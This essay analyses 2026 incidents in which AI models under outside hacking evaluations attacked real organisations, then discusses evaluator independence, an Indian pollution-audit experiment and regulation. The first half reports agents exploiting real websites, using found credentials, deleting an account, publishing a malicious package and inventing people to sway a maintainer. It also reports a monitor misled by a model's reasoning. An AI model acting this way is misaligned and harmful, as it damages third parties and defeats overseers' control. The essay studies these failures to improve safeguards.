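Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). UK AISI had a separate accident with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, AISI's *Incident Report* and a post by OpenAI.

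| | Irregular's tests | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's understanding | The tests had no internet access | OpenAI doesn't say whether it knew the internet was on |
| Evaluator's understanding | The same, according to Anthropic | Agents would use the internet to download tools and attack only the simulated networks |
| Information in the model's prompt | It had no internet access | Which networks it could attack and several systems it could not; no rule on using the internet |
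| Actual situation | Internet access was open, and one fictional target shared its name with a real domain | Internet access was open as intended, but some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |

Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone, but it missed this domain, which was not widely known. Irregular says it also gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target. Anthropic says none of its prompts set limits on where to look for the flag. Both statements can be true, since telling a model where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

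Anthropic has described four incidents. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into unrelated companies' systems after its own target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after accidentally making its target unreachable.

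OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited the real website with the matching name, then found and used credentials to operate it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation. Irregular traced that case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed. Google made a related disclosure in September.

Irregular wrote in August that all the public disclosures after Anthropic's first one concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. That doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The matching name may have affected only one scenario, though the open connection affected several. Irregular's statement predates Google's disclosure, so it doesn't show whether Google's case had the same cause.

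### How long the accidents went unnoticed

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It had identified the incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July.

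The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, so the outside investigation helped uncover it before METR reported anything. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

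Sampling was unlikely to find accidents this rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Irregular adds that the accidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and that hacking tests are meant to produce suspicious activity, which fills their logs.

UK AISI noticed its accident much sooner. The test began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, after agents had been acting on the open internet for up to three days. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

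### The UK AISI evaluation

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code. Agents also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In one run, Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. AISI found no evidence that these incidents caused real-world harm.

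The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled their classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible but don't explain the difference between models. According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. The comparison is rough because agents sometimes built on each other's work and AISI doesn't report which models got the faulty prompts. Weaker models may also have been unable to attempt such attacks.

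### Three causes

**Faulty setup** is the best-supported cause of the Irregular accidents. Irregular and its clients agree that internet access should have been off, and Anthropic thinks the accidents would not have happened if it had been.

Impossible tasks contributed to these accidents. The internal research model lost its target because the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed this run and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. The Opus 4.6 version tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times before the run ended. AISI's faulty prompts may have had a similar effect, but AISI says some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

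The best evidence on the role of unstated limits comes from replays of the Opus 4.7 run. Anthropic restarted the model partway through, changed one piece of information, and measured how often it went on to access the real company's system. It did so in about 69% of unmodified replays and about 67% of replays in which a registration record showed that the business was real. The figure fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and most of the remaining access involved only reading. It fell to zero when the operator explicitly banned access. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real in its reasoning, so the missing information was that the attack was forbidden.

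The evidence is weaker for the AISI accident. AISI lists the missing rule on internet use as a contributing factor, but it has not reported rerunning the test with the rule added.

Better instructions might not have stopped Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the program outputs from the run, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In another replay, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of responses acknowledging that it might be from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before.

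Telling Mythos 5 bluntly that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Reminders of the permitted scope also helped, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. This is a harsh test of instructions, because the model was already pursuing an attack when it got the reminder. Even so, the result suggests that a rule stated only at the start of a run of almost 1,900 actions may lose its effect.

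Anthropic also built new exercises that stated a scope but could not be solved within it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary tests, because another agent was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only when their reasoning correctly described the setting as fake. Still, the exercises show that stating the scope does not always prevent harmful actions.

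Anthropic's judgment changed as it ran these experiments. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on those statements. In July it had also been somewhat reassured that the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

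The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the Anthropic incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. The supply chain explains why one evaluator's mistake affected several developers, but not why Mythos 5 so often did worse than other models in the same test.

### One accident seen through grounding theory

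The Opus 4.7 accident can be interpreted as a failure of grounding, though neither Anthropic nor Irregular describes it this way. Irregular gave its simulated target a company name that also fitted a real company. In a conversation, the model could have asked which one Irregular meant. During the test, it worked for hours with nobody to answer, so nobody corrected its assumption that any related system it could reach was part of the exercise.

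Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target before it moved on to the real company. It had identified the right system at first, which makes the name a less convincing explanation. The misunderstanding was more about permission than the name. The replays support this, since the model changed its behaviour when given information about permission but not when given information about the company.

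A configuration error is the simpler explanation of the accident, and it doesn't require grounding theory. If the network had been closed, Opus 4.7 could not have reached the company, whatever it assumed about permission. The error also explains why models from different developers attacked the same domain. It doesn't explain why notices about permission worked in the replays, but a tendency to follow clear instructions would explain that without assuming shared understanding.

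Anthropic attributes the open internet connection that led to the accident to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but also says that neither company knew about it. If both thought the network was closed, repeating the plan to each other would only have confirmed the mistake, whereas trying to open a public website from inside the test would have exposed it. If Irregular had instead intended to allow internet access, discussing the setup could have revealed the disagreement. Irregular says the access was unintentional, which makes a configuration error more likely.

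### New rules for outside tests

Anthropic published its practices for outside testers on 31 August and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to those practices. OpenAI announced a review on 4 August, so its column below lists topics for that review rather than rules. CyberScoop reported on Irregular's plans later in August.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Irregular |
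|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet by default; check before every evaluation | Expectations for isolation; requests for internet access | New protocols, with details to follow in a white paper |
| Scope | Targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | How to agree on scope | Written setup and assumptions for each test; repeated checks of fictional names |
| Credentials | Keys to the model's API stay outside the test environment | How to handle credentials | No specific rule |
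| Monitoring | Live, covering reasoning, actions and network traffic | Expectations for monitoring | Better log monitoring and more manual review |
| Stopping | End any run that leaves its scope and alert a person | Stop conditions | No specific rule |
| Notification | No deadline for telling other organisations | Clearer notification and escalation | Faster information sharing; agreed terms for sharing transcripts |

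Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable and to have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the real runs. It asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated. Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, so evaluators may also need to repeat the limits during long runs.

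Live monitoring can fail when the monitor relies on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When that reasoning was removed from the transcripts, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but outside testers who build their own monitors should check that these also work when shown only the model's actions.

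Irregular argues that tests without internet access can be unrealistic because real attackers use the internet, and a model that can't download its usual tools may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic will therefore consider exceptions to isolation if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. AISI plans to justify internet access each time and restrict it more precisely. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks have a permitted solution.

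None of these organisations reports an independent check of its remedies. OpenAI has passed on Irregular's assurance that the problems are no longer active, and Anthropic says it has resumed outside hacking tests with its new practices in place. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic does not mention anyone checking whether its testing partners follow the new rules. AISI intends to commission a similar review from METR. METR also runs agent tests of its own, and reported in August that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

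## Who chooses and pays evaluators, and who decides what is published

Anthropic and UK AISI each chose the organisation that would review their accidents. Developers also choose the evaluators for most of the outside work described so far. OpenAI picked its four assessors, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of their teams.

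Working with a developer gives evaluators access they could not get otherwise, but they then depend on the developer for future invitations, often for permission to publish, and sometimes for money. This dependence can weaken even an honest evaluator's judgment. The evaluator might soften a sentence, drop a doubtful finding or agree to study a narrower question.

The best experimental evidence on how such dependence affects auditors comes from pollution control in India.

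### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Regulators, auditors and plants had told the researchers that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, so auditors probably never took some of them.

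The study covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees.
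3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants using the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the engineers' readings there met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For one air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

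Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one, so the gap did not shrink only because more honest auditors had joined.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if these are capped, although Duflo and colleagues think the readings are genuine. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants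 far above the limits, which probably explains why those plants responded most.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure their separate effects. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. The changes also reinforce each other, since repeating the readings gives an auditor little reason to be honest if plants can still choose the most lenient auditor.

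### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result most likely to apply to AI evaluation is that the same auditors report differently when someone other than the company they audit chooses, pays and checks them. The effect would probably not be the same size, because many auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, and none of the cases described so far suggests that AI evaluators do this.

A pollution reading also has a fairly clear right answer, whereas assessing a claim that the risk of sabotage is very low takes judgment. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would therefore be hard. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might mainly reward conventional opinions.

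Repeating tests might work better for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change between visits, but a developer can store a checkpoint and let a second evaluator run the same test on the same model. If a second team repeated each test with a probability of 20%, an evaluator that misreported ten tests would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them repeated. The second team would need access as good as the first team's, and some results would differ without any misreporting because a model's behaviour varies between runs.

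Randomly assigning AI evaluators would be more difficult. In each year of the experiment, 34 to 42 audit firms did much the same standardised work. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a lottery could assign biosecurity experts to examine a training run. An independent body could instead pick at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular job, or choose one itself.

The Gujarat regulator also had powers that a voluntary arrangement lacks. It could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, and about a tenth of the plants in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study began. A developer that has only promised to cooperate can turn away an evaluator it dislikes.

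### Grants, credits and contracts

Many AI evaluators are small nonprofits that rely on grants. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million for its work, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

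Grants let an evaluator work without charging the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits. Credits are less worrying than fees because they pay for the analysis and not the evaluator's salaries, but a developer that supplies them can limit how much the evaluator examines.

An evaluator funded by grants still needs a developer's invitation to get access, and so does a government institute funded by taxpayers. Gujarat's system changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid, so a plant could not drop an auditor for writing an unwelcome report.

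Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. In September 2026, it named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic said it would fund the work itself because the work was urgent and important, and there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. It thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, Tom's Guide reports.

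The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set a stricter standard in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. It had more than 200 signatories by October, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories run or work for evaluators that would benefit from these terms, so there is reason to read the letter partly as a negotiating position.

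The letter doesn't rule out payment, so Anthropic's fee to Accenture would be acceptable if it doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. The joint business group is harder to reconcile with the letter, because Accenture could lose sales unrelated to the evaluation if Faculty wrote a damaging report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that independence and transparency are critical, but even with good intentions, the incentive to avoid a damaging report remains.

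There is still a reasonable case for paying evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. A large consultancy can also supply people that small nonprofits don't have. The Gujarat study supports paying auditors well enough to do audits properly, but through a central fund rather than by letting the audited company choose and pay them.

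A developer could keep paying for evaluations without controlling them if several companies contributed to a fund and an independent board awarded the contracts. The letter calls for a related protection: funding that continues even when an evaluator reaches conclusions a company dislikes.

### Ties through donors and jobs

Grants may also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members depend indirectly on money linked to the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic organisation before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

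The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the work materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test and thinks the answer would be obvious if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

Bak-Coleman maps the connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. METR has also published conclusions that we might expect it to avoid if its grants influenced it as he fears, such as its judgment that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold. Some donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so they could just as easily encourage evaluators to overstate the danger. His main concern, though, is whether the public can trust evaluators, and undisclosed ties could damage that trust even if every report is fair.

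The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes rules on conflicts of interest. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules have gaps. He says that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from a company during the evaluation and worries that a critical report would mean losing both the job and future invitations.

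The forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and excluding people with pending offers. His objection that developers can use future access as leverage would be harder to address, because disclosure doesn't reduce an evaluator's desire to be invited back.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. A long cooling-off period would make bias less likely, but it would exclude some of the people best able to do the work, because evaluators need staff who know how developers train their models. METR's founder, for example, came from OpenAI.

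### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

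Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, because evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports, that it normally redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

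Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of their account in its reply. A right to approve what new evaluators publish gives a developer significant control over the organisations with the least bargaining power. New evaluators need published work to build a reputation, so they have a strong reason to write something the developer will approve.

The companies' main argument is that information could leak to rivals. Both companies may soon go public, and a leaked training method could be worth a lot to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from also working at another.

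The ban on simultaneous work would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer and leave fewer people able to compare practices across companies. If the ban applied only to individuals, an evaluator with enough staff could still send different people to each company.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a secret. A person who knew about past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. One example is the amount of computing power used in a training run. Knowing this could help a rival estimate what the developer did, but an evaluator may need it to judge how quickly dangerous abilities are developing.

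In their letter, the evaluators accept that companies may redact material to protect intellectual property, security, privacy, customers and public safety. They want the redaction process to have a time limit and to cover only critical interests. Without a time limit, a developer could redact nothing and still delay a warning until after the model's release. The evaluators also ask for unfiltered communication with a company's board, which would let directors learn what the company had kept from the public. A board can still ignore a warning, and its members have their own interest in the company's success.

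Existing contracts can be stricter. One that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but most contractors aren't hired to tell the public whether their client is dangerous. The definition of "confidential" therefore matters more than a general promise of editorial independence. If that definition covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can in practice veto publication.

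### Researchers whom nobody invited

Researchers who test public models without an invitation avoid most of these conflicts because they choose their own questions and need no permission to publish. Goyal and colleagues describe a range with a few embedded evaluators who have deep access at one end, and many outside auditors who have more independence but limited access at the other.

Researchers who test models without a company's invitation may break its terms of service. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking developers to protect good-faith testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models without approval. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*, the terms of OpenAI, Google,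 Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research. A suspended researcher might have no formal way to appeal and could lose an account needed for other work.

The letter called for a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not punish researchers who follow agreed rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue, and the technical part protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because an automated filter could suspend their accounts and end a study of jailbreaks even if the company never intended to sue.

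A company might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours, which protect only people who follow established good practice. They also warn against a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible when someone causes real damage. In January 2026, almost two years after the letter, they still listed safe harbours as something developers and policymakers needed to introduce.

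The signatories also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said in 2024 that researchers could have an impact only through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company publicly. In coordinated disclosure, which is common in cybersecurity, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. This works best if the researcher can publish after a fixed period, because a company could otherwise keep the flaw secret by never fixing it.

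Coordination is harder when the same AI flaw can affect several companies. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on a rival's, and Irregular's faulty test scenario affected models from more than one developer. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others' users exposed. A shared reporting centre could warn all the affected companies at once, but it would need good security, since a list of unfixed jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers.

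Bug bounties provide some of this protection for the kinds of flaw a company chooses to include. Researchers studying other problems, such as political bias or emotional dependence on a chatbot, may need a safe harbour more.

### What laws and pledges require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long and, as Reuters reports, doesn't specify how companies should carry out its pledge of independent evaluation. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms of access and publication. thezvi thinks OpenAI's November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall short of what Altman had promised. If so, the accord requires less than OpenAI had already promised.

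The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific but also voluntary. A developer that signs it still appoints its own external evaluators, and the meaning of the "appropriate" access it promises is open to dispute. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and to request access to it, so a developer does not always choose who evaluates its model.

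California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but it doesn't guarantee an outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. Both OpenAI's invitation to METR and Redwood and its terms were therefore voluntary.

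In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic had supported both bills since August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. A registry can help a company or the public find an auditor and check who it is, but it does not by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient auditor on the list.

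The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Fathom also helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, and this would create a market that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the licensing provision. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements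 for frontier developers as proposals.

Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing is not enough. Its pollution auditors had to hold a certificate from the regulator and renew it every two years. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Auditors still reported far more compliance than the engineers found, because each plant chose and paid its auditor and hardly anyone repeated the readings.

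Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body could inspect evaluators' work and withdraw their accreditation. If it could also assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests, it would reproduce more of what changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat. A licensing law that lets developers choose and pay their evaluators would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.
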